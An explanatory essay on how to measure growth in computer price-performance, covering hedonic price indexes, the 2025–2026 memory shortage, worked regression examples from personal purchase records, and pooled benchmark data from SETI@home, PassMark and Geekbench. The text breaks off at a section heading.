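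Hedonic regression avoids the need for matching products. It uses the prices of many models to estimate how much each feature adds to the price, then measures how prices changed for the same set of features. With speed as the only feature, the equation is

ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + d × year

where "year" is 0 for the first year and 1 for the second. The coefficient b measures how steeply price rises with speed, and d measures the change in price at a given speed. Here is an example with four invented chips:

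| Year | Chip | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 100 | $100 |
| First | B | 200 | $160 |
| Second | C | 200 | $120 |
| Second | D | 400 | $192 |

In both years, doubling the speed raises the price by 60%, so b is 0.68. Chip C is as fast as B but costs 25% less. By the first year's pattern, a chip as fast as D would have cost $256, and D also costs 25% less than that. The regression therefore gives d = −0.29, and e^−0.29 is 0.75. A matched-model index cannot be calculated from these four chips because none was on sale in both years. If A had stayed on sale at $100, the matched-model index would not have changed.

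Hedonic regression and price-performance can still give different growth rates. When b is exactly 1, price rises in proportion to speed, and the two methods agree. In the example, a 25% lower price for the same speed means 33% more speed per dollar. But the cheapest chip's speed per dollar rises 67%, from 1.00 to 1.67, because the later chip is also faster, and faster chips cost less per unit of speed.

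The US producer price index, which tracks the prices that producers receive, has used such regressions for desktop processors since 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) reports the first, which used 81 observations from two adjacent quarters. A processor with twice as many cores cost about 58% more when its other features were the same. Quality-adjusted prices rose by an estimated 0.7% between the quarters, with a standard error of about 6%. The data were therefore consistent with anything from an 11% fall to a 13% rise, so one quarter's estimate is much too noisy to show a trend.

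### How unchanging processor prices hid progress

The Bureau adopted regression after Intel changed how it priced processors. Until about 2009, Intel usually cut the prices of older processors when it introduced new ones. A matched-model index picked up those cuts and so recorded much of the technical progress. Later, older processors usually kept the same price until Intel withdrew them.

*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024), a Bureau working paper, documents the change. Every processor that Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 changed price within four quarters, but only 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2013 did. Across 11 consecutive quarterly comparisons between 2015 and early 2018, there were 1,140 cases of a processor remaining on sale from one quarter to the next, and the price did not change in any of them.

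New processors were still better value. Intel introduced the i5-6400 in 2015 at $182 and replaced it in 2017 with the i5-7400 at the same price. The newer chip had the same number of cores and power rating, but its base clock rate was 3.0 GHz instead of 2.7 GHz. For processors listed at $200 to $299, the average PassMark score rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, or about 11.5% a year. Tracking individual processors would have shown no improvement, because their list prices did not change.

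The official processor price index fell by an average of 38% a year in 2000–2009, but its decline slowed abruptly to 4% a year in 2010–2014. Some of the slowdown may have been real, but the index could not show how much. Adams and Sawyer estimated by regression that, in late 2017, newly introduced processors cost about 27% less than older ones with the same features.

The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel used hedonic regression to check the official index. As *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* describes, their results closely matched it from 2000 to 2008, then showed much steeper price falls. Oliner pointed out that neither they nor the Bureau could see what buyers actually paid for older chips, or how many of those chips sold at the list price.

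Regression estimates of how fast prices were falling varied widely, however, depending on which features were included. The economists' preferred regression, which controlled only for a benchmark of single-core speed, gave a fall of 42% a year from 2009 to 2013. Adding eight more features, including the number of cores and the amount of cache, reduces the estimate to about 9% a year on similar data. With only the benchmark, doubling a chip's speed appears to multiply its price by about seven, probably because faster chips also tended to have other expensive features. Each small gain in speed then counts as a large gain in quality. A forecaster who wants performance per dollar can avoid this problem by dividing benchmark speed by launch price, which doesn't require estimating what buyers would pay for each feature.

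### The official computer index and performance-based measures

The official US index for complete computers also shows much slower progress than Nordhaus found. The rates below come from the yearly values in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic purchases* series for computers and are not adjusted for general inflation. If the price falls 20% a year, quality per dollar grows 25% a year, because 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

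| Period | Change in quality-adjusted price per year | Growth in quality per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1990 | −13.8% | 16% |
| 1990–1995 | −14.7% | 17% |
| 1995–2000 | −23.6% | 31% |
| 2000–2010 | −12.1% | 14% |
| 2010–2020 | −3.0% | 3% |
| 2020–2025 | +0.3% | −0.3% |

Between 1990 and 2002 the index fell by a factor of about 13, or 16 after allowing for general inflation of roughly 2% a year. Nordhaus's rate for the same years implies that the price of computing power fell by a factor of about 1,000.

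Nordhaus compared several indexes after removing general inflation. He gave logarithmic rates of price decline, converted here to yearly growth in what a dollar buys:

| What the index covers | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Official: computers and peripherals | 1990–2004 | 19% |
| Official: personal computers | 1990–2004 | 33% |
| Official: semiconductors | 1990–2004 | 66% |
| Academic hedonic study: personal computers | 1989–1999 | 47% |
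| Nordhaus: computing power | 1990–2002 | 78% |

The official semiconductor index comes much closer to Nordhaus's figure than the indexes for complete machines do. This supports one of his explanations, that a PC contains many parts that do not compute and whose prices fall more slowly. Suppose the processor makes up 27% of a PC's price, as in the 2005 Dell, and its quality-adjusted price halves in a year while the other parts become 10% cheaper. The quality-adjusted price of the whole PC then falls by about 21%. But if the maker uses the improvement to double the processor's speed and keeps the PC's price the same, computing power per dollar doubles.

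Another reason is that official indexes have often valued components instead of measuring performance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How BLS Measures Price Change for Personal Computers and Peripheral Equipment* explains that the consumer price index used hedonic regressions for PCs from 1998 to 2003. The Bureau considered the adjustments for chip speed unreliable and never applied them. It then switched to adjusting for the market prices of components. With that method, replacing an i5-6400 with an i5-7400 would not count as an improvement because both cost $182. If the official computer index still uses similar adjustments, unchanging processor prices may explain part of its slow fall after 2010.

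The estimated growth rate also depends on the benchmark. Nordhaus checked his own series against WorldBench, a set of tests for PCs. From 1992 to 2002, performance per constant dollar grew 68% a year on WorldBench and 86% a year on his measure. Shape of Code found that desktop speed on SPEC's integer benchmark rose about tenfold in the ten years from 1992, or 26% a year. Combined with the flat prices in BYTE, this would put growth in speed per dollar near the official index's 24% a year for the 1990s. These estimates differ by too much for inflation to explain, so the choice of machines and tests must matter a great deal.

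The choice of performance measure can determine whether a quality-adjusted price rises or falls. *Performance Measures for Computers* gives a hypothetical example in which the price of a computer rises from $400,000 to $600,000. The quality-adjusted price rises by 11% if the new machine performs 1.5 times as well, but falls by 4% if it performs 1.8 times as well.

A quality-adjusted index is the better choice for an economist measuring inflation or the output of the computer industry, because buyers value storage, screens and connections as well as processor speed. A forecaster estimating how many operations an AI budget will buy needs a performance-based measure, because the value of a DVD drive is irrelevant to that question. The forecaster can still use official indexes to check whether prices are rising or falling, provided that statisticians are tracking those prices. Until 1985, US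 statisticians compiled the national accounts on the assumption that computer prices never changed, while Gordon's hedonic index fell by a factor of more than 1,300 between 1951 and 1984.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Quality-adjusted prices can also rise. Morales (2026) reported in *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months* that laptop memory cost about six times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. The laptop maker Schenker raised its prices and expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. Pritchard (2026) reported in *RAM Prices in 2027* that a 32-gigabyte set of DDR5, the memory type used in most new PCs, averaged about $675 in the US in late November.

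The increase came from demand for AI data centres and a shortage of supply. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high (4.69 / 1.04), although some of the rise may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

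Price indexes for a wider range of hardware also rose. Econbrowser's *October Import Prices Up* (2026) shows that US import prices for semiconductors rose by 33 log points, or about 39%, between January and October 2026. Statisticians in principle adjust that index for quality, so better chips should not explain the rise. Consumer prices for computers and peripherals rose by about 6% in the three months to October, which is equivalent to the 25% annual rate in EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026).

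A PC that cost $1,000 before the shortage, including $110 for memory, would cost $1,550 if memory became six times as expensive and nothing else changed. Its speed per dollar would fall by 35%, although no part of it had become slower or harder to make. A series based on processor prices would show no fall.

Memory prices also affect large AI buyers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. At a 47% share, a 10% rise in these prices raises the cost of the same purchases by 4.7%, even if AI processor prices don't change.

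A shortage distorts a short series more than a long one. Suppose speed per dollar normally grows 30% a year, but the last year's price is 55% too high, as in the PC example. Growth calculated from the first and last years is then 19% a year over five years and 27% over twenty. Ending a short series in 2026 would make a temporary price rise look like slower technical progress.

Researchers should keep the actual 2026 prices in the data, since removing them would hide what buyers paid, and add a second series with memory at its pre-shortage price, adjusted for general inflation. The first series shows what a buyer could afford that year, and the second shows roughly how the technology was progressing. Researchers should treat years of unusually cheap memory the same way, since correcting only for shortages would bias the trend upwards.

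For a forecast, it makes sense to model the shortage as a temporary price increase with an uncertain end date, separate from the long-run growth rate. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly forecasts that add up to a further rise of 8% to 31% during 2027. TrendForce expects contract prices to fall in 2028, according to Pritchard. A forecast for 2027 should start from the high prices, while one for 2035 should depend much more on the long-run trend, which excludes them.

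## Calculating a growth rate from a few consumer purchases

The simplest dataset is a short list of computers with the year, speed and price of each. *My son asks, what will computers be like in 2033?* (Cannon 2008) contains one that Cannon and his son compiled for a school science fair. It has one machine for each year from 1972 to 2007, and a reader can work through the last six by hand.

| Year | Machine | Speed (billion instructions per second) | Price (2007 dollars) | Speed per $1,000 | Natural logarithm |
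|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | HP Pavilion 752n | 5.94 | $1,400 | 4.24 | 1.445 |
| 2003 | Gateway 700GX | 9.73 | $3,800 | 2.56 | 0.940 |
| 2004 | Dell Inspiron 500m (laptop) | 1.96 | $1,300 | 1.51 | 0.412 |
| 2005 | Dell XPS 260 | 18.0 | $2,000 | 9.0 | 2.197 |
| 2006 | Dell XPS 410 | 27.1 | $2,600 | 10.4 | 2.342 |
| 2007 | Dell Precision T7400 | 37.0 | $1,600 | 23.1 | 3.140 |

Cannon had already adjusted the prices for inflation. Dividing speed by price reproduces his speed per $1,000 in all six rows, so his arithmetic is correct, but the speeds are less certain.

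### Where the speeds came from

Cannon says only that the speeds came from the internet, and he and his son apparently didn't time any of the machines. The speeds for the 2003 machine (9,726 MIPS, Pentium 4 Extreme Edition) and the 2006 machine (27,079 MIPS, Core 2 Extreme) match published Dhrystone ratings for the processor alone. The table therefore divides the speed of a processor by the price of a whole computer.

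The later ratings also add up the speeds of several cores. The 2006 chip has two cores and the 2007 chip has four, while the 2002 to 2004 chips have one each. The 2005 rating looks doubtful too. It is nearly twice the 2003 rating, but both machines are listed with a Pentium 4, and Pentium 4 clock rates rose by less than a fifth after 2003. Counting only one core of the 2006 and 2007 machines would cut the fitted growth rate from 51% a year to 17%. The calculations below use Cannon's figures unadjusted, so they apply to software that can make full use of every core.

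### From two end points to a fitted line

The quickest estimate uses only the first and last machines:

growth = (23.1 / 4.24)^(1/5) − 1 = 40% a year

This calculation uses only two of the six machines, and the result changes a lot depending on which two. Starting in 2003 gives 73% a year, and starting in 2004 gives 148%. Starting in 2002 but stopping in 2006 gives 25%.

A log-linear fit uses all six. It finds the straight line that comes closest to the logarithms in the table, in the sense that the squared vertical distances from the line add up to as little as possible. The calculation takes four steps:

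1. Subtract the average year, 2004.5, from each year. The results run from −2.5 to 2.5.
2. Multiply each result by the logarithm for that year and add up the products, which gives 7.23.
3. Square the results of step 1 and add them up, which gives 17.5.
4. Divide 7.23 by 17.5 to get the slope, 0.413.

Since e^0.413 is 1.51, price-performance grew by 51% a year, which is a doubling time of about 1.7 years.

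The fit gives a higher rate than the end points because it also uses the machines in the middle. With evenly spaced years, the slope is a weighted average of the growth between pairs of machines. Growth between the 2002 and 2007 machines was 40% a year and has 71% of the weight. Growth between the 2003 and 2006 machines was 60% a year and has 26%. The sixfold jump from the 2004 laptop to the 2005 desktop has the remaining 3%. The fit averages the logarithms of growth, so averaging the percentages directly does not give the fitted rate of 51%.

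### How uncertain the rate is

The machines lie far from the fitted line. For 2004, the line gives 4.7 billion instructions per second per $1,000, but the laptop delivered 1.5. For 2002, it gives 2.0, but the HP desktop delivered 4.2. To summarise these gaps, a researcher squares the distance of each logarithm from the line, adds the squares (2.03), divides by the number of machines minus two (4), and takes the square root to get s, which is 0.71. Because e^0.71 is about 2, a typical machine's performance per dollar was about double or half the line's value.

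The standard error of the slope measures how much the slope would vary from one such sample of machines to another:

standard error = s / √(sum of squared deviations in years) = 0.71 / √17.5 = 0.170

OnlineStatBook's *Inferential Statistics for b and r* gives the 95% confidence interval as the slope plus or minus the standard error times a value from the t distribution. This value is larger for small samples, to allow for the uncertainty in s. For six machines it is 2.78, so the interval is 0.413 ± 0.473, or −0.060 to 0.886, which corresponds to annual growth of between −6% and +143%.

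So the data from the six machines are consistent with both stagnation and more than doubling every year. If price-performance had not been growing, scatter this large would still produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 7% of the time. Over ten years, growth at the fitted rate would multiply the computing a dollar buys by 62, but at the ends of the interval a dollar would buy either about half as much as before or 7,000 times as much.

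Much of the scatter comes from the 2004 laptop. Without it, the rate falls to 45% and the interval narrows to between 7% and 98%. Leaving it out is reasonable because the other five machines are desktops. But a strict researcher should then also drop the 2003 and 2006 machines, which had expensive top-end processors, leaving three. Deleting machines just because they lie far from the line would narrow the interval without improving the estimate.

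### Why the span of years matters most

*Properties of Regression Coefficient Estimators* lists three things that reduce the standard error: more observations, less scatter around the line, and a wider spread in the explanatory variable, which here is the year. For evenly spaced purchases, doubling the number of machines over the same period divides the standard error by about 1.4, while doubling the period with the same number of machines halves it.

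The intervals below keep Cannon's scatter and his fitted rate of 51%, and change only the number of machines and the years they cover.

| Machines | Years from first to last | Sum of squared deviations | Standard error | 95% interval for yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 17.5 | 0.170 | −6% to 143% |
| 21 | 5 | 48.1 | 0.103 | 22% to 87% |
| 6 | 20 | 280 | 0.043 | 34% to 70% |
| 21 | 20 | 770 | 0.026 | 43% to 60% |

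Six machines bought at four-year intervals give a better estimate of the growth rate than 21 machines bought at three-month intervals. Adding one receipt from the 1990s can improve an estimate more than adding several from last year.

The last 21 rows of Cannon's table, which run from 1987 to 2007, provide a check on the calculation. Their scatter is 0.70, almost the same as for the last six machines, and the interval is about as narrow as the calculation predicts. However, the fitted rate is higher, at 74% a year, with an interval of 65% to 83%.

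That interval is probably too narrow. The formula assumes that each machine's distance from the line is independent of the next one's, but the machines from 1988 to 1991 all fall below the line and those from 1995 to 2000 all lie above it. When neighbouring machines deviate in the same direction, they provide less information than the same number of independent data points.

The interval also doesn't account for the choice of period. Fitting all 36 machines since 1972 gives 49% a year, far below the interval of 65% to 83%. Between the Altair 8800 of 1975 and the Compaq Deskpro 486 of 1990, speed per dollar rose by only about 9% a year. The Altair cost $700 and the Deskpro $14,000, so part of that slow growth reflects a switch from cheap machines to expensive business ones. Cannon lists the same Deskpro model, with the same processor and speed, for $3,200 in 1991, so its speed per dollar rose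 almost fivefold in real terms in a year.

### What a buyer's habits add to the trend

Compared with the machines Cannon looked up, a list of one person's purchases has more reliable prices, but it also reflects changes in what that person wanted. Braverman's list of 13 desktops and laptops has no benchmark scores, so memory capacity is the easiest thing to compare. The same log-linear fit shows memory per constant dollar growing 40% a year from 1991 to 2024, with an interval of 31% to 50%.

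Individual pairs of purchases give growth rates far from 40% a year. In November 2011 Braverman bought a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory for $1,078 in 2024 dollars. Two years later he spent $2,247 on one with 12 gigabytes, a faster processor and twice the solid-state storage. Memory per dollar fell by 28% because he chose a better laptop and most of the extra money went on other parts.

Switching between laptops and desktops can distort the estimated growth rate in either direction. Braverman's February 2007 laptop had 2 gigabytes of memory, and his October 2008 desktop had 8 for somewhat less money. Memory per dollar rose 4.6-fold in 20 months, which would be 150% a year if it were a trend. But the price of a laptop also pays for a screen, a battery and the engineering needed to fit everything into a thin case. If a laptop offers half the speed per dollar of a desktop and the true growth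 rate is 40% a year, a record that begins with a desktop and ends with a laptop five years later will show 22% a year.

Two computers bought by the same person in the same month can differ widely in performance per dollar. *PCs I Have Known* lists a web server built for $572 in June 2014 and a gaming computer built for $1,278 that same month. Their memory ran at 18,095 and 20,618 megabytes per second, so the server offered about twice as much memory speed per dollar. Reused parts also distort the totals. A computer built in January 2004 cost only $557 because its drives and video card came from an older one.

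The timing of purchases also affects the estimate. The owner of the 2014 gaming computer waited a couple of weeks for a processor that Intel was just releasing. Someone who always buys on release day gets a newer chip than the average buyer, but this advantage cancels out when comparing one purchase with the next. A change in the buyer's timing, however, biases the growth rate. Suppose a manufacturer doubles the speed of a chip every two years and keeps its price fixed in between. A buyer whose first chip was about to be replaced and whose last was brand new will overstate progress by a factor of two. This adds about 15% a year to the growth rate over five years, but only 3.5% over twenty.

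Gradual changes in a buyer's spending are harder to notice. *moores constant* calculates doubling times from a blogger's own purchases and warns that he had more money to spend in 2010 than in 1990. Yet he spent less on memory, paying $200 for 4 megabytes in 1993 and $100 for 4 gigabytes in 2010. The amount of memory he bought grew 50% a year, and accounting for the lower price raises the growth rate to 57%.

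The memory in his computers went from 1 megabyte in 1990 to 4 gigabytes in 2010, doubling about every 1.7 years. He predicted that he would have a terabyte by 2024, but he had 32 gigabytes, which is growth of 16% a year from 2010. Memory prices had fallen more slowly than before, but he also wrote that he had fallen even further behind the old trend than the technology had, because he no longer cared about having more memory. His purchases alone cannot show how much of the slowdown was his own choice.

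He was more consistent with hard drives. For years he always bought the model with the most storage per dollar. A fixed rule like that makes a purchase record much more useful, because each purchase shows the best value on the market at the time. But in 2016 he bought a 3-terabyte drive without checking, and later found that a 4-terabyte one was slightly better value.

Buyers also replace computers less often when new ones are only a little better. Braverman bought a main computer every 2.7 years on average until 2016, and then kept one for almost eight years. Only two of his 13 purchases came after 2013. A purchase record therefore tends to have fewer data points from periods of slow progress, which makes a slowdown hard to date.

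### Timing the same programs for decades

Running the same program on every machine removes some of these problems. The programmer John Walker, a co-founder of Autodesk, did this from 1980 and published the results on his website, Fourmilab. His first program, fbench, traces rays of light through a lens. A Commodore 128 home computer took 3,466 seconds for 1,000 runs and a laptop with a 3.4 GHz Pentium 4 took 0.0086 seconds, so the laptop was about 400,000 times as fast.

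Walker (1989) added a second program, *ffbench*, because he expected Autodesk's products to do more arithmetic on large tables of numbers. It carries out about 360 million floating-point operations in a series of Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves of different frequencies. A Sun 3/260 workstation ran it in 2,394 seconds, a rate of about 150,000 FLOP/s. The Pentium 4 laptop took 0.85 seconds, a rate of about 430 million FLOP/s.

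Between these two machines, speed rose 2,800-fold on the Fourier program but 730-fold on the lens program. If 15 years separated the machines, growth would be 70% a year on the Fourier program and 55% a year on the lens program.

The software that translates a program into machine instructions also affects its speed. The same model of IBM PC/AT took 3,290 seconds to trace the lens with one version of the BASIC language and 404 with another, although neither version used the machine's arithmetic coprocessor. Someone who changed both the computer and the language over ten years could mistake that eightfold gain for hardware progress of 23% a year. Silicon Graphics' Indigo² workstation ran the Fourier program twice as fast after a change of operating system and compiler settings. Part of the long-run gain in Walker's lists must therefore come from better software, and running the same source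 code does not separate that part from the hardware gain.

Walker's lists also lack prices and purchase dates, so they cannot give a rate of price-performance growth by themselves. The Raspberry Pi 3, a small and very cheap computer, is one of the most recent machines, but it took 64% longer on the lens program than the older Pentium 4 laptop, so it looks like a step backwards by speed alone. Walker's impression, published on Fourmilab, is that computing power at constant cost doubled about every 18 months, which is growth of 59% a year, but this is a rule of thumb that he did not calculate from the timings.

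### Tracking parts instead of purchases

Blok (2011), in *Trends in Computing*, avoided the effects of his own buying habits by recording advertised prices whether or not he bought anything. From the 1990s until January 2021 he noted what local shops in Canada charged for parts suited to a PC costing under 2,000 Canadian dollars. He then calculated how much memory, storage and processor speed a dollar would buy.

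Blok fitted a line to the logarithms, as in the example above, but gave recent prices more weight, with a memory of 18 months. This makes a change of trend visible much sooner, but it also makes the estimate less precise, because giving old prices less weight has much the same effect on the standard error as shortening the record.

His last update shows very little progress. The ranges are one standard error either way, and all the rates come from his doubling times.

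| Part | Doubling time | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motherboard with processor (adjusted MHz per dollar) | 1,564 months | 0.5% | −1% to 2% |
| Memory (capacity per dollar) | 53 months | 17% | 11% to 24% |
| Storage (capacity per dollar) | −85 months | −9% | −13% to −6% |

Doubling times are hard to work with when growth is close to zero. The growth rate behind Blok's motherboard figure is quite precise and near zero, but expressed as a doubling time of 1,564 ± 5,180 months it looks very uncertain. A negative doubling time means the quantity was halving. Blok averaged the three doubling times and got 511 months, or 43 years. Averaging the three growth rates instead gives about 2% a year, a doubling time of 32 years. The second method is right because a part with slightly slower growth can have a far longer doubling time.

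The processor figure probably exaggerates the slowdown. Blok multiplied each chip's clock rate by a factor for how much work its design does per cycle, from 0.0025 for the Intel 8086 to 1.00 for the Core i7. Intel has sold chips called Core i7 since 2008, and his table gives them all the same factor. If he used that factor until 2021, he missed more than ten years of improvement in work per cycle.

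Events unrelated to technical progress also affected the prices Blok charted. Storage per dollar grew exponentially until late 2011, when floods in Thailand disrupted hard drive production. Memory per dollar hardly changed until November 1995 and then rose sharply, which Blok attributed to the end of a monopoly. He blamed price fixing for another sharp break at the end of 2001. Someone who replaced a computer just before or after one of these events would get a quite different growth rate from someone who bought six months later.

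The slowdown appears in more than one record. Memory per constant dollar in Braverman's purchases grew 64% a year up to 2008 and 17% a year from 2008 to 2024, the same as Blok's last rate for memory. Neither rate lies inside the 31% to 50% interval from Braverman's whole record, so a narrow interval can be misleading when the growth rate has changed partway through. For processors, AI Impacts found in 2015 that price-performance had recently been growing tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year. These figures all describe ordinary PCs and older hardware. The performance per dollar of AI chips, which hardly appear in personal records, has grown about 49% a year since 2023.

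## Pooling data from many people's computers

Combining records from many people averages out individual habits, such as one buyer's switch from desktops to laptops. Large collections come mainly from programs that report the hardware they run on and from websites where owners upload benchmark scores. These sources usually don't record what the owner paid, so a researcher has to find prices elsewhere or ask the owners.

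### The SETI@home computers

SETI@home was a project in which volunteers let their computers search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. Its software, BOINC, reported each computer's hardware whenever it contacted the project's server. *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts* (Heien, Kondo and Anderson, 2010) analyses these reports for 2.7 million computers from January 2006 to September 2010. Between 300,000 and 350,000 of them were active at any one time.

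Each computer reported its number of cores, memory, free disk space and the speed of its cores on two benchmarks, Dhrystone for integer arithmetic and Whetstone for floating-point arithmetic. BOINC ran the benchmarks on all cores at once and took the average, so cores that competed for memory could lower the score. The researchers discarded 3,361 computers with implausible values, such as more than 128 cores.

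| Average per computer | Start of 2006 | Start of 2010 | Growth per year | Forecast for September 2010 | Actual, September 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 1.28 | 2.17 | 14% | 2.45 | 2.44 |
| Memory (megabytes) | 846 | 2,376 | 29% | 3,080 | 2,726 |
| Integer speed per core (MIPS) | 2,168 | 4,120 | 17% | 4,644 | 4,408 |
| Floating-point speed per core (MIPS) | 1,200 | 1,861 | 12% | 2,033 | 2,001 |
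| Free disk space (gigabytes) | 32.9 | 98.0 | 31% | 111 | 122 |

The growth rates in the table use only the first and last averages. Heien and colleagues also fitted curves of the form a × e^(b × (year − 2006)) to the whole period. For integer speed b was 0.1709, and e^0.1709 is 1.186, so the fitted growth was 18.6% a year. For floating-point speed b was 0.1157, which gives growth of 12.3% a year.

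These are speeds per core. Multiplying them by the average number of cores gives a rough speed for the whole computer, because core speed and core count were only weakly correlated. By this estimate, integer speed per computer grew about 34% a year and floating-point speed about 27%, compared with the 41% a year needed to double every two years.

The researchers tracked the ratios between computers with different numbers of cores instead of fitting a curve to the average number of cores. The number of single-core computers for every dual-core one fell by about 40% a year, from 3.3 in 2006 to 0.4 in 2010. Over the same period, the number of dual-core computers for every four-core one fell from 14.4 to 4.7. For memory, they modelled the amount per core and multiplied it by the number of cores. The share of computers with 256 megabytes or less per core fell from 19% to 4%.

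To test the model, they fitted it to data up to January 2010 and forecast the averages for that September. The errors ranged from 0.5% for cores to 13% for memory. Because eight months is a short time, a useful comparison is a forecast of no change since January. That forecast would have been 11% too low for cores and 7% too low for floating-point speed, where the model was off by less than 2%. For memory, it would have been 13% too low, while the model was 13% too high. For integer speed, the model was only slightly better than the no-change forecast.

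Longer-range forecasts depended heavily on the method. Using the core ratios gave a forecast of 4.6 cores on average in 2014, while extending the trend in the average itself gave 3.7.

### Why machines in use lag behind new ones

The SETI@home averages describe an installed base, meaning all the machines in use, old and new. Intel stopped shipping the Pentium 4 in 2008, but 15.5% of the active computers still had one in 2010. The Core 2, which went on sale in 2006, took four years to reach a 32% share.

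The average computer in use lags behind new ones, but this does not necessarily change the growth rate. Suppose new computers get 40% faster each year, sales are steady and everyone keeps a computer for five years. The average computer in use is then 48% as fast as a new one, which puts it about 2.2 years behind. It still gets 40% faster each year, because the lag stays the same.

However, a change in the trend takes years to show up in pooled data. If annual growth in the speed of new computers suddenly dropped to 10%, the average computer in use would still get 34% faster in the first year and 20% faster in the third, and its growth would not fall to 10% until the sixth. If people also began to keep their computers longer, the average speed of computers in use would grow more slowly than that of new ones for as long as the average age of those in use was rising.

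Heien and colleagues found another reason why new machines were scarce in their data. Computers that had joined more recently or had better hardware stayed in the project for less time. They could not explain this pattern, but they thought it was why growth in their data fell below Moore's law. Part of the pattern is an artefact of when the study ended, since a computer that joined in January 2010 could have at most eight months of history by then.

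Graphics cards show a similar lag today. In the October 2026 survey of computers that use Steam, an online game shop, the five-year-old RTX 3060 and the much newer RTX 5070 each had a 3.78% share (Schroth, 2026, *November Steam Survey*).

Data on machines in use also don't show changes in price. Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) reported in *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* that PC shipments fell 4.9% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 while revenue rose, because makers were raising prices. A program that reads a computer's hardware can identify its processor but not what the owner paid. BOINC recorded when a computer joined the project, which may be years after its purchase.

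The 34% annual growth for SETI@home computers is therefore growth in speed, not in speed per dollar. If the average price of a computer had fallen by 5% a year in constant dollars, speed per dollar would have grown 41% a year (1.34 / 0.95 = 1.41). A researcher could look up the launch price of each processor instead, but the result would be speed per dollar for chips, not whole computers.

### Changes in software and in who takes part

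Even automatic measurements are not always comparable. On a message board for Rosetta@home, another BOINC project, the volunteer tw56 (2006) reported in *Are these benchmarks right?* that a new Linux computer scored 553 on Whetstone. A Windows computer of theirs with the same clock rate scored 1,217. Someone replied that the Linux version of BOINC scored about half as much as the Windows version on identical hardware because of how the developers had compiled it. One volunteer tested a single machine under both systems and found that its Linux scores were 45% lower for floating-point arithmetic and 34% lower for integer arithmetic.

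Benchmark scores that are too low on Linux hardly affect the SETI@home trend. Linux computers rose from 5.1% of the total in 2006 to 7.3% in 2010. If they all scored half of what they should have, their growing share lowered the measured average speed by about 1% over four years. If one person replaced a Windows computer with a Linux one, the same error would hide half of the improvement.

Volunteers also had a reason to raise their scores, because most projects based credit on the benchmark results. Some Linux users installed modified versions of BOINC to get the same credit as Windows users. Heien and colleagues believed that very few volunteers compiled their own benchmarks, so they treated the measurements as mostly uniform.

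Changes in who takes part can affect the results more than software does. *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal* (Lilly, 2026) attributes the RTX 3060's return to first place in the October Steam survey to a shift in which regions took part. A month later, the RTX 5070 led again, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026).

*PC's with 64GB of RAM plummet 18% as memory prices soar* (Liu, 2026) describes data from users of CPU-Z, a program that identifies a computer's parts. In these data, PCs with 64 gigabytes of memory became 18% less common in a year. Few people take memory out of a working computer, so the data probably overrepresent new PCs, whose owners like to check what they have bought. When prices change, the mix of PCs in such a sample changes faster than the mix of all PCs in use.

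### Price-performance from PassMark and Geekbench

Benchmark websites get their scores from owners who choose to test their computers. AI Impacts (2017) used one of these sites, PassMark, to measure the price-performance of graphics cards. PassMark ranked cards by benchmark score per dollar, and the Internet Archive had saved copies of the ranking from different dates. AI Impacts recorded the 95th percentile of the top 50 cards in each copy, which is roughly the third- or fourth-best card. A line fitted to the logarithms of these values gave a doubling time of 3.7 years up to early 2017, or growth of 21% a year.

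The goal was to find the cheapest computing available, but the very best entries were too erratic to use. High values appeared in one copy of the data and were gone in a later one, although a card that was good value in 2012 should still have been available in 2013. Errors in the prices or scores were the likely cause. A card listed at $10 instead of $100 would take first place with ten times its real value, but it would move the 95th percentile by only one position in the ranking.

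The size of PassMark's catalogue can still affect the 95th percentile. The list always had 50 cards, and the third-best card in it was also the third-best in the whole catalogue. If the catalogue doubled in size, the third-best card would probably offer more performance per dollar even without any technical progress.

Each copy listed the prices on its date, so an old card could rank highly after a price cut. This suits measuring the best deal on a given day, but AI Impacts did not know where PassMark got its prices. As a check, it also calculated peak speed per dollar from specifications and launch prices, mostly from Wikipedia. The result was growth of 15% to 26% a year, consistent with the PassMark result.

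AI Impacts also warned that its researchers often found mistakes because a result looked unbelievable, so the mistakes that remained were more likely to make results look believable. Agreement between the two estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if different people had produced them.

Bergal based her estimate of 16% a year for processors on multi-core scores from Geekbench 5 and launch prices from Wikipedia and WikiChip. She adjusted the prices for inflation, calculated each year's 95th percentile of score per dollar and fitted a trend to the results. She started in 2006 because earlier years had at most two chips each. In a year with 20 chips or fewer, the 95th percentile lies between the best and the second-best chip, so it protects much less against errors.

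A straight line fitted Bergal's data as well as an exponential curve did, and she chose the exponential because exponential growth has been more common in the history of computing. The choice affects forecasts. At 16% a year, score per dollar rises eightfold in 14 years and eightfold again in the next 14. If it instead rises by the same amount each year, and grows eightfold in the first 14 years, it less than doubles in the next 14.

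Both results are now history, and neither benchmark covers AI chips, whose recent growth of about 49% a year is much faster.

### The fall in PassMark's averages in early 2025

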